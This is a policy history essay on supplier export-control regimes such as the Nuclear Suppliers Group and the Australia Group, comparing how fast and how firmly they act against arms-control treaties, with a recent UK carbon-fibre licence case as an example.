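# Supplier export controls as a faster first response than treaties

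## What supplier regimes are and how they differ from treaties

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common export rules and apply them through their own national laws. Four such groups operate today, covering nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and conventional arms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and the Australia Group in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran. In both cases, civilian trade had helped a weapons program, and exporting countries began to coordinate their controls without waiting for a new treaty.

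That history is the basis for arguing that when a new danger appears, the few countries that sell the ingredients can agree on rules sooner than the whole world can negotiate a treaty, and that these rules serve as a stopgap until something firmer exists. The argument is newly relevant because AI may help people turn ordinary laboratory supplies into weapons, and because governments now restrict exports of AI chips.

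### One refused export

In October 2024 the British firm Cygnet Texkimp applied to export machinery for making carbon fibre to Rydena, a new client in Armenia. Carbon fibre is used in aircraft and sports equipment, and also in missile casings and the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Equipment for making it can therefore be a dual-use item, meaning one with both civilian and weapons uses.

A licensing office starts with the control list, which sets out the goods, software and technology that need an export licence. In Britain, exporters need a licence for anything on the national military list or the lists of dual-use items, according to the UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*. Many dual-use entries originate in the supplier regimes. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), which Britain kept in its own law after leaving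 the EU, requires updates to the common dual-use list to match the commitments that governments have made in the regimes.

In the Armenian case the office made a mistake at this step. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minster of State for Trade* (2026), which summarises the trade minister's account to a parliamentary committee, the government's Export Control Joint Unit decided that the machinery needed no licence. The unit reviewed that decision only after a report in the Guardian in 2026, and found that one component did fall under dual-use controls. None of the equipment had left the country, and the firm applied again. The unit processes about 16,000 licences a year, and the minister called such errors extremely rare.

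Officials assess the risk of each application to export a listed item, and much of that assessment is about the buyer. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), for example, they consider whether the stated use makes sense, whether anyone has refused this buyer before, whether the buyer has diverted earlier purchases, and how credible the middlemen are. (Guidelines are the agreed conditions under which participating states permit or refuse an export. Participating states are the governments that belong to a regime and have a say in its decisions.) Officials also look at export controls in the receiving country and in any country along the route. They should refuse if they judge that the goods are for a weapons program or that there is a significant risk of diversion.

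Three British ministries, for trade, foreign affairs and defence, reviewed the carbon-fibre application. In April 2026 the trade minister, Chris Bryant, refused the licence, citing national security and the risk that the goods would reach "an undesirable end-user". Britain made the decision alone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for one, does not decide collectively on licence applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply.

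Besides the list, a regime adds rules for what happens after a refusal. Britain's refusal achieves little if a firm in another country fills the order. Governments in a regime therefore notify one another of refusals and accept a no-undercut rule, under which they agree not to approve a sale that another participating state has refused without first consulting that state. Suppose Rydena now asked a manufacturer elsewhere in the same regime for the same component. That manufacturer's government, having seen the British notice, would have to consult Britain before granting a licence, but it would not have to refuse.

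The rule is also narrow. The Australia Group adopted its version in June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* (2021). It applies to exports that are "essentially identical" to the refused one, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee. On a literal reading, it does not cover a buyer who orders through a new company. It also does not apply to refusals under a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, suspects or is told by the authorities that a weapons program will use it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often consultation stops a second sale, because the group keeps its exchanges about refusals strictly confidential, as Brockmann explains in *The Australia Group at 40* (2025).

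### The comparison with treaties

A regime's guidelines are not binding under international law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls itself a voluntary association and avoids the word "member" because it is not based on a treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) likewise places no legally binding obligations on its participants. The commitments acquire legal force when each government writes them into its own export law. Since 2004, as Brockmann notes, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to have an adequate export control system. The resolution does not oblige any state to adopt a regime's lists.

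A treaty binds each state that ratifies it, and the major weapons treaties restrict the weapons a state itself may have. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to make, keep or use chemical weapons, whereas the Australia Group regulates only what its participants sell. This difference mattered when the group first met in 1985. The United States and the Soviet Union both held chemical weapons then, as Ford points out in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022), and international law prohibited only their use. Governments could agree to stop supplying other countries' programs without giving up chemical weapons of their own.

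Some treaties also regulate supply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts it in Article III.2, alongside the treaty's ban on new nuclear powers. Speaking on behalf of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's chair, Tropepi (2026) told the treaty's parties in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that the article covers neither technology, such as reactor designs, nor dual-use equipment. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers only transfers, but *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that key arms suppliers and recipients still had not joined by the end of 2025.

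Any state may join the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a supplier regime's existing participants decide who can join it. To join the Australia Group, a country must make, export or transship items on the group's lists, have export laws with penalties it is willing to enforce, and get every current participant to agree. A state outside the regime can become an adherent by declaring that it will follow the regime's rules, but it gets no vote on them. The Australia Group (2026) lists only three adherents, which are Kazakhstan (2015), Albania (2025) and Montenegro (2025).

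Treaties can provide for inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons monitors compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements that the NPT requires. No supplier regime has inspectors to check its own participants, and NTI, an American nonprofit, notes in its profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the group has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. But a treaty doesn't guarantee verification either. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and in June 2026 the Australia Group was still encouraging the convention's parties to make progress on compliance and verification.

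Under a supplier regime, national courts penalize firms that violate export controls, but a government that licenses a sale against the regime's guidelines risks little more than its partners' anger. A state that breaks a treaty violates international law, and other states can take the matter to the UN Security Council, though the Council may not act.

Ratification adds years to a treaty after negotiations end. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. They signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997. A supplier regime's decision needs no ratification, but each government must still write it into national rules, which takes time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) posts changes to its lists every year, while the IAEA publishes a consolidated version every three years, most recently in April 2026. Each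 government decides which publication to act on, so a change from 2023 could reach one country's law that year and another's in 2026.

### The four regimes and their forerunners

The table gives each regime's subject, size and decision rule. The entry for the Wassenaar Arrangement relies on NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and the other membership figures come from the groups themselves.

| Regime and starting year | Subject | Current participants | Decision rule |
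|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 governments | Consensus |
| Australia Group, 1985 | Chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment relevant to chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU | Consensus; between meetings, sometimes by silence until a deadline |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and their parts | 35 countries | Consensus |
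| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1995 | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods and technology | 42 countries | Consensus |

The regimes decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a change to guidelines, lists or membership. Russia can do this in three of the four regimes, since it belongs to all but the Australia Group. Each government makes its own decisions on individual export licences. The regimes ban few exports outright. The MTCR guidelines absolutely prohibit only the export of production facilities for the regime's most sensitive class of items.

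Two older bodies shaped these arrangements. The United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to try to keep military and advanced civilian technology from communist states during the Cold War. Ford dates its creation to 1949. It grew to 17 states and, according to NTI, had a secretariat of about 30 people in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, but no treaty or charter. Its members kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods, and could export the most sensitive items only if every member agreed. Each government could therefore veto an ally's sale, which no government can do in today's four regimes. The lack of a treaty also made CoCom easy to loosen. Its members relaxed the rules on China several times between 1972 and 1985, as Washington's relations with Beijing improved. They disbanded CoCom in March 1994,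 after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the more permissive Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it.

The Zangger Committee, by contrast, grew out of a treaty. Article III.2 of the NPT forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing or using it, to states without recognised nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase. According to the committee's own account, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), fifteen states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what the phrase covered. They also wanted terms that would keep commercial competition fair, since careful exporters lose business to careless ones.

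The result was the "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. The committee set three conditions for buyers outside the treaty: no use in nuclear explosives, safeguards on the supplied item and the material it produces, and the same safeguards on any re-export. Governments accepted the terms by exchanging notes in which each promised to apply them through its own law, and the IAEA published them in September 1974. The committee still exists and has 39 members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later went further and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which means international inspection of all of a country's nuclear material and facilities, not only the imported ones. So a supplier group can also come after a treaty and fill in what the treaty left vague.

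### The stopgap argument

The case for supplier regimes as a first response depends on seven premises.

1. Suppliers can agree on common rules sooner than the parties to a treaty could.
2. Refusing exports delays a weapons program for long enough to be useful.
3. The rules reach the items that matter. These include intangible transfers, which are exports of know-how, software or data by electronic means, teaching or remote access.
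4. Participating states enforce the rules on their own firms, even when a sale is lucrative.
5. Outsiders and home production cannot fill the gap. An outside supplier is a state or firm that can sell a controlled item and that the regime does not bind; a second-tier supplier is an outside supplier that is itself a recent proliferator. Home production grows through indigenization, which means learning to make at home what a country can no longer import.
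6. The rules do not undermine wider law, including the promises of peaceful trade that weapons treaties contain.
7. Participating states can go on agreeing as technology and politics change. Failing that, they need plurilateral controls, which are matching controls that a smaller set of willing states adopts outside the regime's formal decisions.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Governments might agree within months on a list that omits the one machine a program needs. They might write a complete list but fail to check what their firms ship. Even a well-enforced list does little if the buyer can get the goods elsewhere.

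The failures also have different consequences. If suppliers act no faster than treaty negotiators, a regime loses its main advantage over a treaty but may still slow weapons programs. If omissions, lax enforcement or outside sellers let the goods through, the regime causes no delay, even if governments set it up quickly. A regime that antagonises the countries it excludes might slow their programs now but make a later treaty harder to reach. One whose participants stop agreeing will work for a while and then fall behind the technology. The argument for supplier controls is only that they slow a program while governments arrange something better, so a determined state's eventual success does not by itself refute it. Judging the argument requires knowing how long the controls delayed that state and what other governments did in the meantime.

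## How quickly the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed and began to work

The case for supplier regimes starts from speed, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group is a good case for measuring it because the shock that prompted the group, India's nuclear test, has an exact date, 18 May 1974. How long the group took to form depends on which step counts as its formation: the first meeting, the agreement of a text, its publication, its entry into national law, or the start of working procedures, meaning regular meetings and a routine for reporting refused sales. A secret text can change what a government licenses, but firms cannot follow rules they have never seen, and the rules bind them only through national law. Working procedures matter because buyers change their methods, and suppliers who never meet are slow to respond. The suppliers first met eleven months after India's test, but they had no working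 procedures until almost eighteen years after it.

### From the Indian test to an agreed text

India made the plutonium for its device in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed, and the sale came without international inspection, as Stewart (2025) explains in *Finally a functional regime*, a history of the group based mainly on British archives.

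American officials had worried about nuclear exports even before the test. In March 1974 an interagency committee proposed talks among the countries that sold enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), an annotated collection of US records. A bomb program needs either enrichment, which concentrates the kind of uranium that can sustain an explosion, or reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The officials' main difficulty was France, a large exporter that had refused to sign the NPT and took no part in the Zangger Committee. Other suppliers might ignore that committee's rules if they expected to lose sales to France.

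Within three weeks of the test, Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, endorsed consultations among suppliers. On 2 August 1974 he decided to go ahead with them, starting with Moscow and Paris. Later that month his advisers offered him a choice between a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters and a large, well-publicised conference. He chose the quiet meeting, probably because a small group would be easier to manage and more likely to agree. Washington invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany.

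By late December, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had accepted. Japan had not replied, and West Germany would come only if France did, so the French government in effect set the pace. French diplomats feared joining what would look like a cartel of nuclear "haves", and they feared being outvoted and then blamed. President Ford raised the matter with President Giscard d'Estaing that month, and months of secret talks followed. In April 1975 Kissinger gave the French three assurances. The group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not touch contracts already signed, and its meetings would be informal and confidential. He was in a hurry by then, because West Germany was preparing to sell nuclear technology to Brazil under safeguards that Washington thought too loose. (The two countries signed that deal in June.)

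The documents date the group's first meeting to April 1975, though many accounts give November. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, written to Kissinger by two National Security Council staff members before the next session in June, reports that the seven governments held confidential talks in London on 23 April. The National Security Archive's guide gives 25 April, but the earlier date fits the arrangements better because Britain had offered London for 23 April, with the 24th in reserve, according to *Pages 5-7 from FCO 66751* (2023), an archive's summary of Foreign Office papers. The seven met again on 18–19 June and in mid-September, which makes the November session the fourth. British numbering also supports the April date. *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of another file, lists the April 1977 session as the seventh, which works only if the count starts in April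 1975.

In that first session, the seven broadly agreed to require the Zangger Committee's three conditions and added a fourth, physical protection of the exported items. Their serious differences were over enrichment and reprocessing exports. France would not make such exports conditional on inspection of the buyer's whole nuclear industry, and West Germany generally sided with France. According to Elliott and Lodal, the others would not adopt terms stricter than France would accept, regardless of their own views.

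The negotiators had a text by 5 November 1975. *Page 30 from FCO 66759* (2023) records that the French government approved it around 28 November and that a working group settled the accompanying trigger list on 1 and 2 December. By the second measure, the group took about a year and a half from the test and six and a half months from its first meeting.

The guidelines contained the four conditions from April and some new ones. A buyer of an enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. Safeguards also covered the technology, so a country that copied an imported enrichment or reprocessing plant had to open the copy to inspectors. Suppliers promised "restraint" in selling such plants at all. The trigger list included everything on the Zangger Committee's list and added technology, including the know-how for running a centrifuge plant.

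The guidelines took much longer to publish. Two days after the date on the text, the British minister Roy Hattersley told Parliament only that officials had met and that the talks were confidential, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 07 November 1975 vol 899 c370W* (1975). The secrecy became awkward because newspapers had already reported on the talks, exporters needed to know the rules, and developing countries suspected a cartel. In September 1977 the group, by then fifteen governments, agreed to publish, and the IAEA issued the guidelines in February 1978, three years and nine months after the test.

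The guidelines took effect in national law at different times. Governments could apply much of the text through their existing licensing systems, but some needed new laws to apply all of it. More than two years after the suppliers agreed the text, three of the fifteen governments publishing it still could not fully apply its rules on technology transfers, one of its main additions to the Zangger Committee's rules. In letters printed with the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each said that they lacked the necessary laws. They promised to apply the rules fully once they had them, but gave no deadline.

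### Why full meetings stopped in 1977

The guidelines did not make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, although most of the seven governments wanted this. So a country that opened an imported reactor to inspectors could still build another plant with its own technology and keep them out of it. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials believed that four of the seven governments supported the condition and that two more would accept it if France did.

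France objected that the condition was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", as the US official George Vest summed up the French view in *Memorandum from George S. Vest to Secretary of State* (1975). France had declined to sign the treaty, which it regarded as discriminatory because the treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. The other suppliers were now asking France to demand the treaty's central obligation from buyers that had also declined to sign. The French offered instead to require safeguards on any material that an exported plant produced, and argued that this would have the same effect in practice. This would not have had the same effect in a country with a separate plant that never handled imported material.

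Commercial interest may have mattered as much as principle. Tadeusz Strulak, a Polish diplomat who attended meetings in the 1970s and 1990s and chaired the 1992 session, wrote in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993) that some suppliers refused to go beyond the 1977 conditions because they wanted the sales. France's insistence on exempting existing contracts fits that view. But France also gave up some business. By January 1976 it had reportedly decided to stop exporting reprocessing technology, including a planned sale to South Korea, and it later cancelled a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. The question is hard to settle because France has closed its nuclear records to researchers, and historians know its motives mainly from what its diplomats told the Americans and the British.

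Kissinger had declined to press France on full-scope safeguards for fear of losing its participation. The Carter administration, which took office in January 1977, did press, and in April most delegations backed a British-Soviet draft that would have added the condition. But the group decided by consensus, so majority support was not enough. According to a telegram the State Department (1977) sent two days after the September meeting ended, the French and West Germans had approached the meeting wanting to end the whole effort. The Soviets planned to attack them for blocking progress and were threatening to leave. American diplomats aimed only to keep the group going, and they secured a French promise of another meeting in 1978, "as necessary".

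No such meeting took place. A working group on overlapping controls met in mid-1978, and after that the suppliers as a group did not meet again until 1991. One reason was a rival forum, the international study of the nuclear fuel cycle that Carter's administration had launched. Carter's main concern was reprocessing, and his administration hoped the study would persuade other countries that they did not need it. A week before the September meeting, the State Department had told its Paris embassy that the study could not do the suppliers' work, but the study became a reason to put that work off. *Pages 15-17 from FCO 661098* (2023) records that in 1978 both France and West Germany opposed another meeting until the study was over. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of Carter's nonproliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had kicked the safeguards question "into the long grass".

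French officials also argued that a new meeting would achieve little and would again make outsiders feel that the suppliers were ganging up on them. A meeting was indeed unlikely to achieve much, since France itself did not intend to change its position on the main question. But when the group stopped meeting, its other work stopped too. Dual-use items, which officials called "grey areas", had come up in the talks, but the group had not yet discussed them seriously.

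### The revival of 1991 and 1992

On 5 March 1991, delegates from all 26 states that had by then accepted the guidelines met in The Hague, more than thirteen years after the last full meeting. The chronology only partly supports the usual explanation, which is that suppliers were responding to Iraq's secret nuclear program. That program had relied heavily on imported equipment, much of it dual-use, but the UN inspectors who uncovered its full extent did not begin work in Iraq until May. Several suppliers had been trying to restart the group for years, and a committee at the NPT's 1990 review conference had called for full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. Strulak recalled that suppliers were already coming round to tighter dual-use controls late in 1990, before the Gulf War made the danger obvious. Carlton Thorne, the American who chaired the working group on dual-use items, likewise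 said that nobody had suddenly discovered the problem because of Iraq, though he credited the war with creating the support that made early agreement possible.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed quickly. Its working group met four times in nine months, finishing at Interlaken in January 1992, even though many dual-use items had commercial buyers and governments with nuclear weapons had their own programs to protect. The British Ministry of Defence, for example, worried that the new rules might make it harder to buy parts for British warheads. On 3 April 1992, in Warsaw, 27 states adopted a list of about 65 dual-use items and guidelines for exporting them. Suppliers were not to sell a listed item for use in nuclear explosives or in an uninspected fuel cycle, or where the risk of diversion was unacceptable. A separate memorandum provided for at least one meeting a year, exchanges of information,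 and notices of refused licences. Japan's mission in Vienna handled the paperwork. The rules took effect on 1 January 1993.

The Warsaw meeting also adopted full-scope safeguards, after a decisive change in French policy. France told other governments in March 1991 that it was ready to accept the condition, announced in June that it would join the NPT, and joined in August 1992. Stewart attributes the change to the end of the Cold War, which made France's policy of standing apart less useful, and to French hopes of leading new disarmament initiatives. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had all adopted full-scope safeguards as national policy by October 1991, according to *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), and Germany was proposing to add them to the guidelines.

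Most of the other suppliers had already adopted the condition on their own. Canada did so in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978, Japan in 1989 and Germany in 1990. The Warsaw decision made it a common policy, with exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. The group exempted India in 2008. For most of the two decades after Warsaw, the suppliers could not agree on stricter rules for enrichment and reprocessing plants than the "restraint" of 1975.

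### How much the 1970s guidelines mattered

Stewart argues that the group became a functional regime only in 1991–92. By 1977, in his account, the suppliers had a longer trigger list and limited agreement on the terms of sale. They had no common rule on full-scope safeguards or dual-use items and no system for warning one another about particular buyers, and then they stopped meeting. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking unlisted parts for centrifuges, but because of these gaps it later had to approach other suppliers one by one.

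Strulak gives the earlier period more credit. Governments applied the guidelines through their national systems during the years when the group did not meet, and twelve more states from both sides of the Cold War accepted them. The guidelines also covered sales by any supplier to any state without nuclear weapons, while the Zangger Committee's rules bound only suppliers inside the NPT, so France, the most important supplier outside the treaty, now had conditions to apply.

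Some contemporary evidence suggests that the talks affected actual sales. In *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum*, Elliott and Marcum reported to the White House in January 1976 that the talks had made France and West Germany more alert to proliferation, and they cited the French decision on reprocessing exports. Their report should be discounted somewhat, because they served the administration that had started the talks and because Washington was also pressing South Korea directly. They also acknowledged that the text would not have prevented a transfer like West Germany's to Brazil.

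The two accounts can be reconciled because they concern different trades. The 1975 guidelines dealt with reactors and complete plants, which a handful of firms sold openly with their governments' knowledge. The group agreed on rules for those sales within about a year and a half, and they probably did some good. But it had no rules for buying ordinary industrial parts through middlemen, which became the main method in the 1980s, until January 1993. Strulak concedes that neither the guidelines nor the list changed in that time, although the Zangger Committee kept updating its own list. He also concedes that the provision for consultations went largely unused.

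Stewart goes further and thinks the group would probably have coordinated dual-use controls if it had kept meeting, but his own evidence gives some reason for doubt. British officials hesitated to involve the Soviet Union, a founding participant, in anything to do with Pakistan, because they feared Moscow would exploit it politically. France preferred informal approaches and could have blocked a common list. Regular meetings would have made dual-use controls easier to agree on, but the controls might still have come late.

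### Speed compared with treaties

The table compares the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two rounds of agreement with the other regimes and three treaties. "In effect" means entry into force for treaties, but for regimes it means only that governments had begun to apply the rules, some later than others.

| Agreement | Talks begin | Text agreed | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, first guidelines | April 1975 | November 1975 | 1976; published February 1978 |
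| Nuclear Suppliers Group, dual-use rules | March 1991 | April 1992 | January 1993 |
| Australia Group | June 1985 | Lists in stages; formal guidelines 2002 | Country by country |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1983 | April 1987 | April 1987 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1993 | Founding agreed December 1995; rules July 1996 | Late 1996 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958 for a full ban; July 1963 for a partial one | July 1963 | October 1963 |
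| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first US draft) | Opened for signature July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 (working group) | September 1992 | April 1997 |

Supplier regimes were generally faster than treaties, and the obvious explanation is that they are informal. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, does not fit this explanation well. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text in Moscow in under two weeks in July 1963. The treaty was binding and needed ratification, including a vote in the US Senate, but it was in force by October. No supplier regime has gone from negotiation to working rules so quickly.

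The small number of governments involved does not fully explain the speed of agreement either, although it looks like a better explanation, since only three governments negotiated the test ban and seven the first nuclear guidelines. Seven allied governments, negotiating without the Soviet Union, needed about four years to agree on the Missile Technology Control Regime. In 1991–92, 27 governments from both sides of the former Cold War divide took thirteen months to agree on dual-use controls and on the safeguards condition that a much smaller group had failed to agree on in the 1970s.

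None of the quick agreements required resolving the hardest dispute. The three powers had argued since 1958 about a ban on all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on inspections to detect underground ones, so in 1963 they left underground tests out. In 1975 the suppliers likewise left out full-scope safeguards. By 1992 France had come to accept those safeguards, so there was little left to dispute. The test ban also built on five years of talks, and the supplier guidelines built on the Zangger Committee's list. A group facing a new danger without such a list would probably take longer to agree.

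Informality still helped in one way, by letting the group include France at once, though only on terms that let France block the other members' decisions. France would not have joined a formal institution in 1975, and it stayed outside the NPT until 1992, so any arrangement that depended on the treaty would have lacked one of the largest exporters.

The comparison also favors the supplier regimes because treaties require more of governments. Governments that join the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention accept limits on their own weapons, whereas suppliers had only to agree on conditions for sales that they already licensed. The Arms Trade Treaty is a closer match because it also regulates only transfers. The process began with a UN resolution in December 2006 and produced an agreed text in April 2013, and the treaty entered into force in December 2014. This was much slower than the suppliers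 of 1975, although almost every country took part. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly and passed it by a vote a few days later, an option that a supplier regime does not have.

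## The Australia Group before and after the Chemical Weapons Convention

A supplier regime that began as a stopgap needs a reason to continue once a treaty takes effect. The Australia Group is a better case for studying this than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because the NPT was already in force when the nuclear suppliers first met. The Australia Group first met in 1985, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, so the group spent about twelve years without the treaty and has spent almost thirty alongside it.

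"Stopgap" could mean three things here. If the group was a bridge, meant to last only until a treaty was in force, we would expect its members to have lifted their controls after 1997, at least for countries that had joined the convention. If it was a permanent supplement, controlling items that the treaty leaves out, we would expect them to have worked for the treaty and kept the controls as well. If it became a substitute, because exporting countries felt safe enough behind their own controls to stop working for a treaty, we would expect them to have been half-hearted negotiators.

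### From the UN report to common controls

According to *Four Decades of the Australia Group* (2025), from the Indian defence institute IDSA, specialists sent by the UN Secretary-General reported in March 1984 that Iraq had used nerve agent and sulphur mustard against Iranian forces. This violated the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The investigators also found, according to the Australia Group's *History*, that Iraq had bought at least some of its precursors, the chemicals used to make a weapon agent, through legitimate trade. The textile industry then made heavy use of one mustard precursor, thiodiglycol.

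Within weeks, in April 1984, several governments began to require licences for exports of some of the chemicals, each with its own list and its own way of applying it. The Australia Group's *Background Paper* records that buyers were soon trying to get around these controls. The obvious method was to order a chemical from a country that had not listed it. In April 1985 Australia proposed that the governments with controls meet to harmonise them, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June.

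That was fifteen months after the UN report, slightly longer than the nuclear suppliers had needed after India's test. The Brussels meeting settled on a first core list of only five chemicals, according to an October 1996 chronology from the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In May 1986 the participants added a longer "warning list" of 35 chemicals. Governments shared this list with their chemical firms and asked them to report suspicious orders, but the group did not commit governments to requiring licences for everything on it.

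The core list had grown to only eight chemicals by the end of the Iran–Iraq war in 1988, and to 13 by the end of 1990. In May 1991 the participants agreed to control 50 precursors, and a year later raised the number to 54. Pressure on them had increased after the press revealed in the late 1980s that Western firms had helped build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya, and again after the Gulf War of 1991, when the public in most member countries wanted assurance that their own industries were not supplying such programs.

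The group met fairly quickly but took another six years to put most of the precursors it had identified under common controls. For much of that time, the first response was uneven national licensing and voluntary reports from industry. The delay somewhat weakens the case that export controls are faster. But the convention took even longer, and no other international agreement then regulated the sale of these chemicals.

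The group's procedures developed at a similar pace. Participants agreed in May 1989 to notify one another of refused licences. The American chronology dates a no-undercut policy to June 1993, so participants apparently followed some form of the rule nine years before they wrote the present version into formal guidelines.

### Equipment, biology and the five lists

Weapons programs buy equipment as well as precursors. In December 1989 the group adopted a warning list of chemical production equipment, and two years later it moved to export controls on such equipment.

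The group turned next to biological items. It had biological weapons on its agenda in December 1989 and adopted guidelines on them in June 1990, before UN inspectors had begun work in Iraq. Its first export controls on microorganisms and toxins followed in December 1991, and a full package covering agents and equipment in June 1993. IDSA attributes the move to the inspectors' discovery of Iraq's biological weapons program, and the group's own history cites evidence from the early 1990s, but the dates suggest an earlier start. The Iraqi revelations probably had more effect on the details, since the group revised its lists in October 1995 in response to them.

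The group now has five lists. The precursor list, in the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025), has 91 entries. The second list covers equipment for making chemicals, and it shows how regulators try to separate weapons use from ordinary industry. Under the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026), exporting a reactor vessel requires a licence if the vessel holds between 100 and 20,000 litres and every surface touching the chemicals is glass, titanium, a high-nickel alloy or one of several similar materials. These materials resist corrosion, which is useful for making nerve agents but also many medicines and pesticides. The list covers pumps, valves, heat exchangers and storage tanks on the same principle. It also includes sensitive gas detectors and the incinerators that destroy chemical weapons. Equipment specially designed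 for a civil purpose such as food processing is exempt if its design makes it unsuitable for chemical agents.

The third list covers biological equipment, including high-containment laboratories and fermenters. The fourth covers human and animal pathogens and toxins, including Ebola viruses and foot-and-mouth disease virus, and the fifth covers plant pathogens. The equipment lists also cover related technology, including its intangible transfer. The chemical controls exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

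### What the convention controls in trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their closest precursors. Schedule 2 contains chemicals, such as the ink solvent thiodiglycol, that have no large-scale industrial use but may have smaller legitimate ones. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics.

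The convention's trade rules depend mainly on whether the buyer's country has joined it. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-parties, and may transfer them to one another only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. For the first three years after the convention took effect, a party selling Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party had to obtain an end-use certificate, a statement of what the buyer would do with them. Since April 2000 the convention has banned Schedule 2 trade with non-parties, but Schedule 3 sales to them still require the certificate. Every party must also ensure that toxic chemicals and precursors, including unscheduled ones, are transferred only for permitted purposes, but each government decides how.

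| Item | Specific trade rule in the convention | Australia Group control |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | No trade with non-parties; narrow purposes between parties | Licence for three precursors |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | No trade with non-parties | Licence for listed precursors, even if the buyer's country is a party |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | End-use certificate for non-parties | Licence for listed precursors, even if the buyer's country is a party |
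| Unscheduled precursors | None | Licence for 51 chemicals |
| Chemical production equipment | None | Licence for listed items |
| Pathogens and biological equipment | Outside the convention, apart from two toxins | Licence for items on three lists |

The convention restricts trade with non-parties partly to push countries into joining. Nearly all have now joined, so these restrictions affect very little trade today. A government that wants to examine an order from a fellow party has to rely on its own licensing law, and the Australia Group harmonises its members' licensing laws.

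The group's precursor list has also diverged from the convention's schedules. Of the 91 precursors on the list, 40 appear in the schedules and 51 do not. The group has added 37 precursors since 1996, when it controlled 54. If the list's numbering follows the order of addition, as the early entries suggest, only six of those 37 appear in the schedules.

### The dispute over Article XI

Article XI of the convention commits the parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of chemicals and related information for permitted purposes, and requires each of them to review its existing rules on chemical trade and make them consistent with the convention's aims. According to Brockmann, non-aligned states argued during the negotiations that these provisions would rule out barriers to the chemical trade.

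Their argument has some force. A country that joins the convention gives up chemical weapons, declares its relevant industry and lets inspectors in. If exporters still examine its orders exactly as before, accepting inspection has done little for its trade. It may also object to a group of exporters judging its conduct when the convention has created an international organisation to do that.

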